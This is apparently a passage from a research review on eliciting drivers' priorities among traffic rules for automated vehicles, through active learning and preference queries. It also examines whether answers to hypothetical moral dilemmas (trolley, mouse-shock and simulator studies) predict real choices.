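Some rules can't be told apart because no possible situation separates them. In a simulated taxi, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are equivalent, since nobody can deliver a passenger they haven't picked up. This does no harm until the environment changes. The same is true of two traffic rules that can't conflict on the roads where the car drives.

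People can also give the program hints in words, such as "a delivery has to follow a pickup." Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 percent. Wrong hints did no harm if the program used them only to decide what to check first. But if it used them to exclude formulas, it found the right rule in only 54 to 74 percent of runs.

Helou and colleagues similarly suggest that annotators comment on each choice. For example, if a driver waits behind the wide truck described earlier, a comment such as "there wasn't enough room" might show whether it was clearance or the line rule that outranked progress.

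The biggest gap in Roy and Huang's tests is that every answer was correct. Their program permanently removes any formula that disagrees with an answer, so one mistake can eliminate the right rule. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance of 37 right answers in a row is about 2 percent. Roy and Huang plan to study real users and unreliable answers. For now, a program that keeps probabilities, like the one in the van example, seems much safer for questions about priorities.

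Roy and Huang's program also learns a rule's content rather than its priority. Other recent work comes closer to learning priorities. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) use comparisons, rankings or demonstrations to learn how much weight to give the parts of a temporal-logic specification, while guaranteeing that the result stays safe. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 data. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) is about preferences between whole formulas.

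In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) study how to learn a strict order of importance among a product's attributes from a record of what people chose. They show that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. If the attributes have one fixed order of importance, a computer can find the best-fitting order efficiently. These results concern past choices, so they don't help with choosing the next question.

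The methods needed to learn priority orders by asking people exist, but nobody seems to have combined them. A full test would express the rules in temporal logic, track how probable each priority order is, and choose conflicts for real people to judge.

### Choosing where a person acts

A program can also choose the situation and let the person act in it, so the answer is an action rather than an opinion. For example, researchers could put a driver in a simulator with a van in their lane and steady oncoming traffic.

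*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks and tries to minimize surprises, which are tasks where it does worse than the person would have done. The paper gives an efficient way to learn the person's reward function when the program can choose the tasks, and a limit on the total number of surprises when it can't. It also covers programs that can change a task's rewards but not its environment. In the van example, researchers could keep the same street and vary the bonus for arriving on time.

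In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where the program would do worst with what it has learned so far. In one example, a person walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. If the program watches them in the same maze every time, it will see them visit only one goal. If it changes the maze after each walk, it can find all three goals and most of the lava.

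To choose the next environment, the program solves

$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

*T* is an environment, *π* is a way of behaving and *R* is a candidate reward function. The difference in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the behavior does than the best possible behavior under *R*. For each environment, the program finds the behavior with the lowest average regret across the candidates. It then picks the environment where even that behavior has high regret.

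After one crossing at the van, this method would choose steady traffic as the next situation, just as information gain would. On a clear road, both remaining orders favor crossing, so the regret is zero. In steady traffic, one order favors squeezing past and the other favors waiting, so any choice could be wrong.

The two methods differ when some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose a program is unsure how a driver would rank two rules about parking neatly, and how the driver would rank two rules that protect pedestrians. Either answer may provide one bit of information, but the regret is probably much larger for the pedestrian rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues see this as an advantage of using regret, because a program that only reduces uncertainty may ask about things that never affect behavior. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) applies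 similar reasoning to comparisons, since different weights can lead to the same behavior.

However, regret requires a number for how bad each mistake is, which a strict order doesn't provide. The method also looks for the worst environment regardless of how often it occurs, so it could choose a situation that no driver will ever meet. Multiplying the regret by a rough estimate of how common the situation is would fix this second problem, if such an estimate is available.

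We don't always need to identify the person's reward function completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 result that observing behavior in sufficiently different environments can guarantee good predictions in new ones, even if the reward function remains somewhat uncertain. For priority orders, this means we could leave two rules unranked if they never conflict where the car will drive.

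Actions have disadvantages too. A driver in a simulator shows only their favorite option, but could rank three videos in less time. They may also avoid the conflict in a way the designers overlooked, or pass too close to the van because they steer badly. Many of Palan and colleagues' participants struggled to control the robot arm, and their demonstrations reflected their skill as well as their preferences.

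### Drivers who don't fit the model

All of these methods rely on assumptions about the people who answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when those assumptions are wrong. The study simulated people who chose between pairs of options with 3 to 15 features, and compared two kinds of active learning with randomly chosen questions.

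One assumption is that the person's real priorities are among the candidates. In some of the simulations, people followed a short series of if-then rules, while the program modeled them as adding up weighted features. When there were few features, active learning was often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. It still helped when the mismatch was small, for example when only a few features affected each other's importance.

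In the van example, suppose a driver puts progress above the line rule on most streets but below it near schools. If all the questions show an ordinary street, the driver crosses the line each time. The program is then unlikely to compare the two again, so it will probably never discover the exception. A few random questions would give it a chance to do so. Chang and colleagues found a better fit when they let the order vary by scenario, which is weak evidence that people's orders depend on context but enough to justify including some random questions.

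Researchers can also widen the set of candidates. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a much more flexible function of the features, and still finds that the program learns faster from chosen questions than from random ones. But a more flexible model usually needs more answers because it has more to learn.

Active methods also assume that people don't change their minds partway through. Keswani and colleagues changed their simulated people's preferences after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the better of the two active methods usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse, because their questions were based on answers that no longer applied.

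People seem to be inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues describe an experiment by Boestler and colleagues (2024) in which participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants saw some pairs on more than one day, and for certain pairs, 10 to 18 percent of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Answers varied more when people found the choice difficult.

We can use these figures to estimate how many questions it would take to find one person's order for 14 rules. If 10 percent of yes-or-no answers are wrong, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information, so the task would take about 68 answers on average even if every question were ideal. If 18 percent are wrong, it would take about 114. For 65 people, the second figure is about 7,400 answers, less than a fifth of the number Helou and colleagues collected. The real saving would be smaller, since no program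 can always find an ideal question, and their data had other uses.

These estimates also assume that people answer hard questions as reliably as easy ones, which is probably their least realistic assumption. An answer that is right 60 percent of the time gives about 0.03 bits of information, and one that is right 90 percent of the time gives about 18 times as much. A program that treats both as 90 percent reliable will become far too confident after a few of the less reliable answers. In Helou and colleagues' data, the random forest matched the crowd's verdict on 93 percent of the pairs where annotators agreed most, but on only 61 percent of the pairs where they were most evenly split.

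Active learning can cope with this if it takes the difficulty into account. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, the better active method still beat random questions when people made more mistakes on close choices. It usually lost this advantage when people's underlying priorities varied a lot from one question to the next. Bıyık and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it can avoid hard questions only if it accurately models what people find hard.

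If we ask only easy questions, about large breaches, we learn which rule people put first when a lot is at stake, but not how small a breach has to be before they ignore it. To find that point, we have to ask about cases close to it, where answers are least reliable. It seems best to establish the order of the rules with easy questions first, then ask repeatedly about the few thresholds that would change what a car does.

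## Whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict real choices

Researchers who pose a dilemma usually want to know what people would do in a real one. If a driver says they would wait behind a van while there is steady oncoming traffic, we infer that they rank clearance above progress. On the road, the same driver might squeeze past. Transfer is the degree to which answers to posed dilemmas match choices in real conflicts.

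We can judge how well answers match real choices by checking whether each person does what they said they would, whether the same proportion of a group chooses each option, or whether the answers and the choices give the same order of priorities. Suppose researchers ask 100 drivers in each of three towns what they would do behind the van in steady traffic, then film them when it happens.

| Town | Said they would wait | Waited | Waited, of those who said they would wait | Waited, of those who said they would squeeze past |
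|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 60 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

In town A, the proportions of answers and choices match exactly, but a driver's answer does not help predict that driver's choice, because 60 percent waited whichever answer they had given. In town B, the proportions are 30 points apart, but most drivers put clearance first in both their answers and their choices, and everyone who said they would squeeze past did so. In town C, the answers still help predict what each driver does, but most drivers said they would keep their distance and most then squeezed past.

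A machine that learns one person's priorities from hypothetical answers works only if those answers predict that person's real choices. For a regulator who wants one set of rules for everyone, either town A or town B would be enough.

### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports the best-known test of whether hypothetical answers predict real choices, an experiment at Ghent University. First, 208 students filled in an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem. They rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be in each to harm one person to save several. Each student's average rating measures their preference for "consequentialist" choices, which are based on an action's outcome.

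One to two weeks later, the students came to a laboratory one at a time. They saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Fifteen students never came and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, leaving 192 students. No mouse received a shock, and the researchers told each student this immediately afterwards.

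A separate group of 83 students answered the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse dilemma and were asked whether they would press the button.

A norm against inflicting harm conflicts here with a norm to prevent greater harm. Of the students who faced real mice, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only read about the mice said they would press it. Refusal was about twice as common in the hypothetical version, at 34 percent compared with 16 percent. The groups are fairly small, so the 18-point difference could plausibly be anything from 7 to 29 points. Most students put preventing greater harm first in both versions, much as in town B.

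Bostyn and colleagues tested whether a person's answers to the ten dilemmas predicted their choice about the mice. The answers predicted choices in the hypothetical version, where each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise a 66 percent chance to about 81 percent. In the real version, each point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise an 84 percent chance to about 88 percent. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

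The questionnaire also measured empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of hard thinking, among other things. Several were related to students' answers to the ten dilemmas, but none predicted what they did with the mice. Students who had favored consequentialist answers to the dilemmas did, however, press the button sooner, have fewer doubts about their decision and feel less uncomfortable making it.

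This is a harder test of transfer than it may seem, because no student answered a question about the mice and then faced them. The researchers compared students' judgments about people in ten other situations with a choice about mice. They also asked what was appropriate rather than what the student would do. The hypothetical group answered everything in one sitting, whereas the real group had a week or more to forget their earlier answers. Drivers' answers about the van may well predict what they do behind a van better than these students' answers predicted their choice about the mice.

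### Disputes over the mouse data

The experiment drew four commentaries in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ, so they tested the difference directly. It was not significant (p = 0.32), and the study had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored no difference by 3.47 to 1.

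In a reply to all four commentaries, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agree that the study was too small for this comparison. They had planned it around the real choice, and report that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74 and a 97 percent chance of detecting one of 2.14. If the ten dilemmas had predicted real choices as well as they predicted hypothetical ones, the study should almost certainly have detected the relationship.

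Those power figures look too high. The published odds ratio of 1.35 and its test statistic imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. With an interval that wide, the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14 per point is a little over one half. The power calculation may have used a different scale for the questionnaire.

Bostyn and Roets also calculate a Bayes factor of 5.11 for a stronger link in the hypothetical version, divide it by Evans and Brandt's figure, and conclude that a stronger link is about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. But 5.11 seems to be the odds that the link is stronger rather than weaker, since Evans and Brandt's estimate and its standard error give almost the same odds. If so, the two figures can't be compared this way, and a direct comparison favors no difference over a stronger hypothetical link by about two to one.

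Even that result depends on how large a link the calculation allows for. The original paper reports a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favor of no link between the ten dilemmas and the real choice. Its alternative hypothesis is so broad that an odds ratio of 12 per point would be unremarkable. If the alternative instead assumed odds ratios nearer 1.6, the same data would favor no link by only about 1.5 to 1.

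Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the students' answers by subtracting the rating of one option in each dilemma from the rating of the other, to measure how strongly each student preferred one option. This difference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077, or 0.038 if we count only the expected direction). The Bayes factor was 0.95, which is no evidence either way. Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction assumes the two ratings vary equally, which they don't, and treats a student who approves of both options like one who approves of neither. They add that the ratings for doing nothing failed to predict even the hypothetical choice.

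Both sides raise valid points about the method, but their estimates are similar. The data fit a weak link between hypothetical answers and real choices about as well as they fit no link, and they don't rule out a moderate one.

Plunkett and Greene make a more basic objection, that trolley dilemmas are meant to show how people in general think, not to predict what individuals will do. Psychologists learn most by comparing cases. People generally approve of diverting a trolley with a switch but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, and psychologists can learn from that difference how people think. Plunkett and Greene say that criticizing the dilemmas for not predicting behavior is like criticizing an optical illusion for not predicting who has good eyesight. Bostyn and Roets reply that differences within people and differences between people are both useful to study. A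 similar distinction applies to priorities. If nearly all drivers accept crossing a solid line on a clear road and reject it near a bend, their answers are useful for writing a rulebook, even though they don't distinguish one driver from another.

Another commentary accepted the findings. Bostyn and Roets say its main point was that few people ever face such a dilemma but everybody judges those who do, so it is worth knowing how people think about hypothetical cases. They agree, but think these conflicts are more common than the commentary suggests, and give white lies as an example. This commentary may be the most relevant of the four to machines. People might want a car to follow the priorities they endorse on reflection, even if they would break those priorities themselves when in a hurry. In that case, a mismatch between their answers and their behavior wouldn't show that the answers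 were wrong.

### Lost meals and sacrificed money

*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, the fourth commentary, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, describes one of their earlier experiments, in which answers and choices differed in the opposite direction. In 2014, they gave British and Chinese participants a choice about children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children were about to lose a meal already set aside for them, and a participant could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. Other participants only predicted what they would do.

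| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice and shocks, Belgian students | 66% | 84% | +18 points |
| Children's meals, British participants | 91% | 80% | −11 points |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | −24 points |

People were more willing to harm one mouse than the hypothetical answers suggested, but less willing to take a meal from one child. The Chinese participants resemble town C, since a large majority said they would switch but slightly under half did. A split that close to even is weak evidence that their real priorities were the reverse of their stated ones, but the majority for switching did not hold when the choice was real.

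Bostyn and Roets think the two experiments are too different to compare closely. The meals would not have existed without the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever participants did. The children were also on another continent and would feel the effect weeks later, whereas the mice were in the room. These differences are reasonable explanations for the opposite results, but they mean nobody can yet predict which way people's answers will be wrong in a new situation.

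In a further experiment from 2015, Colman and colleagues added a version of the meal dilemma modeled on the footbridge dilemma. Participants could save the five meals by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Fewer people judged this permissible than judged the switch permissible. Plunkett and Greene regard this contrast as the most useful result of such dilemmas, but it didn't clearly extend to behavior, since the researchers found no significant difference in how many people took each action. People who judged an action right were more likely to take it, so judgments did help predict what individuals would do.

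In both the mice and the meals dilemmas, people choose between harm to some and harm to others, and have nothing to gain themselves. But in many driving conflicts, one option saves the driver time. The closest parallel to these conflicts is a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues. As Colman and colleagues describe it, people said they would give up more money to spare someone mild electric shocks than they gave up when the money and the shocks were real. People can say they would wait two minutes behind a van without losing any time, so answers about progress may well be biased in the same way.

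### Shocks to people

Later experiments found that individuals' hypothetical answers predicted their real choices somewhat better. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. The people receiving the shocks were working with the researchers. Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. Neither the participants' distance from the potential victims nor the victims' gender made a significant difference.

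Bostyn gives more detail in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* and is less impressed by the result, calling the connection between answers and choices "only very modest". Participants had answered the hypothetical dilemmas two weeks before the laboratory session, including one about whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. In the laboratory, they could walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder.

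Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. According to Bostyn, a participant's first choice did not predict the second. About two-thirds repeated their choice, which is close to what chance would produce. If 77 percent of people redirect the shock each time and the two choices are unrelated, 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 percent, will repeat their choice. The repeat rate was also 65 percent in an earlier version of the study, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), which had 438 participants.

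We can hardly expect a questionnaire answer to predict a real choice if one real choice doesn't predict another a few minutes later. However, the second choice involved a different conflict. Somebody had already suffered, so a norm of sharing burdens equally now applied, and it could conflict with reducing the total pain. A participant who switched may therefore have had the same priorities throughout.

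For the other recent experiment, *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier. This time the tracks held bags of money, each representing a one-dollar bonus for another participant. In 15 scenarios, people chose whether to leave the trolley on the main track or divert it. On either track, the trolley destroyed any bonuses in its path. The researcher then picked scenarios and decision-makers at random and carried out their choices.

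People who had always minimized deaths in the earlier questions were 13 percentage points more likely to always minimize lost bonuses, after controlling for age and several other characteristics, which is a respectable result for answers several years old. But this measure includes scenarios with one empty track, where a person can save everybody's bonus and no norms conflict. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with at least one bag on each track, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant by the usual two-sided test. A six-question test of whether people think past a tempting wrong answer predicted their choices more reliably.

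Dickinson also cites a 2025 replication of the mouse experiment, and describes the results of the work with mice as mixed.

The evidence that hypothetical answers predict real choices is stronger outside moral dilemmas. Evans and Brandt cite a 2009 analysis of 82 studies that found a hypothetical measure of how much people care about others' gains reliably predicted whether they cooperated in both real and hypothetical situations. A person's answers therefore probably do carry over to real choices to some extent, though the link looks weak for conflicts in which every option harms someone.

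### Why answers and choices differ

Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use hypothetical answers more than real actions to look virtuous. Refusing to hurt an animal sounds kind, so this could explain why more students refused on paper. But the pressure to look good was not obviously weaker in the laboratory, where an experimenter stood in the room while the student decided, and refusing meant letting five mice suffer, which doesn't look kind either.

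Disbelief is a more serious problem for the mouse experiment. Colman and colleagues doubt that the students believed in the shocks, because psychology's earlier fake-shock experiments are so well known. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would follow, the students answered 55 percent on average. Bostyn and colleagues emphasize that only 12 students were completely certain there would be no shocks, and that most felt very uncomfortable. The results were similar without those 12 and did not depend on how skeptical the students were.

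It is hard to say how disbelief would affect the choice. Someone who only counts harm would choose the same way given a 45 percent chance of real shocks, because the doubt reduces the expected harm to the five mice and to the one mouse in the same proportion. But someone with a firm rule against hurting animals might be more willing to press a button that probably does nothing. That could explain both the higher rate of pressing and the weak link to earlier answers. The human experiment gave real shocks and found a clearer link, which fits this explanation, but it was also larger and involved people instead of mice, and either difference could account for the clearer link.

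Emotion is another possible explanation. Colman and colleagues think the "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people fail to appreciate how strong feelings will affect their behavior, could explain both the mouse results and FeldmanHall and colleagues' results. But a common theory of moral judgment links refusing to do harm with emotion, and sacrificing one to save several with deliberate reasoning. On that theory, if real mice arouse stronger feelings than described ones, more students should have refused when the mice were real. Bostyn and colleagues point out that fewer did, and virtual reality studies have found a shift in the same direction. Emotion may still matter, for example through sympathy for the five mice, but then it could push people either way.

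Written dilemmas also leave out things that matter to people. In the human experiment, some participants thought two people could bear pain more easily because they had each other, while the third was alone. One spared the third person partly because they were "already unlucky to be sitting alone". Others preferred to leave the outcome to fate so they would not be responsible for it. These reasons would be easy to miss in a question that gives only the number of victims. Similarly, a driver behind a real van may notice a cyclist in the mirror or an impatient driver following them, neither of whom was in the written question.

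This last cause is probably the easiest to reduce. Researchers can add the missing details to the question, or ask people what else they would want to know. It is harder to give people experience of a situation they have never been in, and Bostyn and colleagues suggest that this lack of experience is another reason people misjudge what they would do.

### The cost of imperfect transfer

We can measure the damage in bits, as with the information gain used to choose questions. Suppose a driver in steady traffic is equally likely to squeeze past or wait, and that their answer matches their real choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. The answer then provides

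$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information about the choice. The last column of this table extends the earlier estimate of how many ideal questions it would take, on average, to find one person's order for 14 rules.

| Answers that match the real choice | Bits per question | Questions for 14 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 37 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 68 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 131 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 306 |
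| 60% | 0.03 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A hypothetical answer that correctly predicts the real choice 80 percent of the time provides little more than a quarter of the information that a perfect predictor would. At 50 percent, it is no more informative than a coin toss. Below 50 percent, answers become more informative again as accuracy falls, provided researchers know to reverse them. Reversing answers that are wrong 80 percent of the time makes them right 80 percent of the time.

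The table also assumes that the errors on different questions are independent, which fails when the same question is repeated. In the kidney experiment that Keswani and colleagues describe, people sometimes contradicted themselves, and repeating a question can correct such slips. But a driver who sincerely believes they would wait will say so every time. If that belief has an 80 percent chance of being right, a hundred repetitions still provide no more than 0.28 bits.

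When nearly everyone makes the same choice, hypothetical answers can match real choices at a high rate without helping to predict them. Since 84 percent of students pressed the button for the real mice, predicting that everyone would press it would be right 84 percent of the time, and the questionnaire is useful only if it improves on that guess. If half the students scored a point above average on the ten dilemmas and half scored a point below, knowing a student's group would provide about 0.01 bits of information about the real choice at the reported odds ratio of 1.35, and only about 0.09 bits at 2.7, the top of the confidence interval. Answers about the same conflict would presumably predict better, but an 80 percent match rate is a hopeful assumption that none of these experiments has tested.

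Researchers need a much weaker link between hypothetical answers and real choices to learn a group's priorities than to predict what each person will do. Suppose 60 percent of drivers would really wait, and each driver's answer has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, whichever choice that driver would make. Then 56 percent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) will say they would wait. The errors make the majority look smaller but do not reverse it. A survey of 100 drivers would identify the right majority about 89 percent of the time, and a survey of 1,000 would almost never get it wrong.

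Surveying more people doesn't correct a bias they share. Suppose 60 percent of drivers would really squeeze past, but half of those say they would wait because it sounds more responsible. The other 40 percent would wait, and say so. In the survey, 70 percent say they would wait. The margin of error is about 9 points either way with 100 respondents and less than 1 point with 10,000. The larger survey would therefore make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion that most drivers would wait.

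We could correct for a shared bias if we knew its size, but the bias in one conflict may be a poor guide to the bias in another. Based on the mouse experiment, we would add 18 points to the share of people who say they would sacrifice one to save five. In the meals experiment, this correction would predict that 91 percent of the Chinese participants would click the switch, but only 49 percent did. For the British participants, it would predict an impossible 109 percent.

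Observing some real choices in the same kind of conflict would be safer. Filming a hundred drivers behind real vans would give the true proportion to within about 10 points, which is precise enough to reveal a 30-point bias in a survey of any size. But this works only for common conflicts, such as vans in the lane.

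## Whether judgments about traffic conflicts match driving

Nobody seems to have asked drivers what they would do behind a stopped van and then filmed the same drivers behind a real one. Existing studies of traffic conflicts are less direct, and they differ in what people know, how long they have to decide and what they stand to lose.

| Evidence | What the person knows | Time to decide | What is at stake |
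|---|---|---|---|
| Written or pictured dilemma | What the researcher chose to include, often with certain outcomes | Usually unlimited | Nothing |
| Rating of a clip | The whole scene, often including what happened next | Usually unlimited | Nothing |
| Driving in a simulator | What is visible from the driver's seat | Often 1 to 4 seconds | The participant's time, but nobody's safety |
| Driving on a road | The same, plus experience of the car and the street | Whatever the traffic allows | Time, money and people's safety |

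Simulators may make people look more willing to give up clearance for progress than they are on the road, because waiting behind a simulated van takes real time but squeezing past it can't scrape a real car. People answering a written question face neither the wait nor the risk of a scrape.

### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in a virtual car with a different obstacle in each of two lanes, including objects, animals and people. Participants chose a lane with the arrow keys and had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

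In some trials, one lane was empty, so participants had no reason to hit anything. They still hit the obstacle in 2.8 percent of these trials when they had four seconds to choose, and in 12 percent when they had one. If they make mistakes at the same rate in harder choices, a four-second choice gives at most 0.82 bits of information about what the person meant to do, and a one-second choice gives at most 0.47. Cutting the time from four seconds to one would then remove over 40 percent of the information, even if everyone's intentions always matched their judgments.

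When people had four seconds to decide, a model that gave every obstacle its own value predicted 91.6 percent of their choices, and a model with only five categories of obstacle did almost as well. A simple ranking of people above animals and animals above objects would probably explain most of these choices.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people had four seconds to make similar choices. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, at most 12 participants hit the larger group.

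Some trials also involved a traffic rule. German law punishes driving on the sidewalk, but participants could drive onto it to avoid a group in the street. Most did, even though they hit one person there. The street always held more adults than the sidewalk in these trials, so the number of people could have outweighed the rule every time. Trials with one adult in each place would have shown more clearly whether the rule mattered.

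In other trials, participants could save a group by driving off a cliff. In the best-fitting model, people switched to sacrificing themselves once the group reached five. But participants were in no real danger, and some thought the car was too slow to kill anyone it hit. In *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers, Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) list one study of 15 people in which nobody chose self-sacrifice and another of 40 people in which about 82 percent of choices were self-sacrificing. The scenarios differed, but the range is so wide that it would be unwise to infer from any of these studies what people would do at a real cliff.

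### The same dilemmas in words

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared written dilemmas with simulated ones. In the first experiment, 85 people made choices in both a text version and a realistic 3D version. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds per choice, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. A second experiment, with 93 people, compared the four-second limit with limits of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

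Participants spared children about 90 percent of the time and elderly people about 10 percent of the time, with only small differences between versions. The very short limits weakened the preference for the young. The four-second limit had no clear effect, probably because most people took about four seconds even with unlimited time. Text and 3D differed most clearly in the second experiment, where participants spared the elderly more often in 3D, possibly because they mistook some of them for younger adults.

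Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that written and virtual dilemmas measure very similar things. That seems right for a group's average preferences, although several of their comparisons were inconclusive. They did not report how often the same person made the same choice in both versions, which is what matters for learning one driver's priorities.

Their dilemmas also concern which person to hit, so they mostly involve one rule and different victims. In the footbridge dilemma, a rule against pushing someone conflicts with saving five others. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 70 percent of participants pushed the person in virtual reality, but only 10 percent of those who read about the situation said they would. Each group had 20 people, but a larger repeat gave similar results. The van dilemma also involves two conflicting rules, so answers about it may match driving less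 closely than answers about whom to hit.

### Steering under pressure

A person who presses an arrow key knows a choice is coming and doesn't have to control a car. In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) instead put 32 drivers in a full-size car surrounded by screens. The drivers had just rounded a curve and were going 45 miles per hour when five pedestrians emerged from the fog two seconds ahead. For half of the drivers, one pedestrian was crossing from the left, while for the rest the left side was empty.

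Seven of the 16 drivers in the first group swerved toward the single pedestrian. In an earlier virtual trolley problem that gave people more time, 89 percent chose to save the larger group. Samuel and colleagues conclude that two seconds is too short for drivers to make the choice they would make with more time.

The drivers with an empty lane help explain why, since only ten of those 16 avoided the five pedestrians even with no one else to hit. If about 62.5 percent of drivers can swerve in time, and about 44 percent swerve when it means hitting one person, then roughly 70 percent of those who can swerve choose to do so. That estimate is very uncertain because the groups are small, but a machine that ignored the empty-lane trials could infer that most drivers would rather hit five people than one.

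Samuel and colleagues also asked the drivers whether vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. Their answers did not significantly predict what they had done. Average agreement was at least 4 out of 5 among both those who swerved and those who didn't, so the question was unlikely to distinguish the two groups.

*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) comes closest to a direct test. Sixteen people drove in a simulator for at least ten minutes without incident before a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and into their lane. Their brakes failed, so they could only swerve left into the bus, swerve right into barriers, or hit the truck. Afterwards, they watched a video of the situation and chose the response they considered most ethical.

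At the wheel, seven drivers spared the bus. In the interview, 11 chose a response that would have spared it. Half of the drivers did what they later called most ethical, and the published percentages imply these counts:

| Response judged most ethical | Spared the bus | Hit the bus |
|---|---|---|
| One that spares the bus | 5 | 6 |
| One that hits the bus | 2 | 3 |

About 45 percent of the drivers who thought it most ethical to spare the bus had done so, compared with 40 percent of the others, so we can predict almost nothing about what each driver did from the judgments. Judgment and action matched for eight of the 16 drivers, and we would expect 7.6 matches if the two were unrelated. With so few drivers, however, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

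The mismatch between interview answers and driving may have little to do with priorities. Four of the 11 participants who chose to spare the bus in the interview picked braking, perhaps thinking they could avoid the crash altogether, but braking was useless in the simulator. Pradhan and colleagues counted any driver who didn't swerve as sparing the bus, even one who had only tried to brake. None of the participants described the crash as an ethical choice, and some may not have noticed the school bus.

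Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested whether reflexes could explain choices like these. They showed 31 students a similar scene with a city bus and swapped the positions of the bus and the truck in half of the trials. The students spared the bus about 80 percent of the time when the truck pulled out, but only 40 percent when the bus did. The students swerved right about twice as often as left.

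An observer who saw only one arrangement could easily mistake this habit for a priority. More time to see the vehicles did not consistently raise the share of choices that spared the bus, which was 44 percent with four seconds, 74 percent with five and about 60 percent with seven. All the students went through the scenes in the same order, so practice may also have affected these figures.

### Everyday conflicts

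These experiments concern emergencies, but a driver behind a van usually has time to think. Researchers at North Carolina State University proposed replacing trolley problems with realistic traffic scenarios, and planned to use people's judgments to design more interactive experiments (NC State, 2023). Two years later, the abstract of a study using low-stakes written scenarios still described everyday traffic decisions as underexplored (NC State, 2025).

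Everyday conflicts should be easier to test than emergencies. A simulator can create the van problem without failed brakes or thick fog, and drivers can take as long to decide as they would on the road, so their choices should depend less on reflexes, though impatience may matter more.

### Ratings of real scenes

People have also rated possible responses to real traffic scenes in Xu and colleagues' dataset of unusual Waymo clips. A rater finds the moment when the problem first becomes visible. A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each from 0 to 10.

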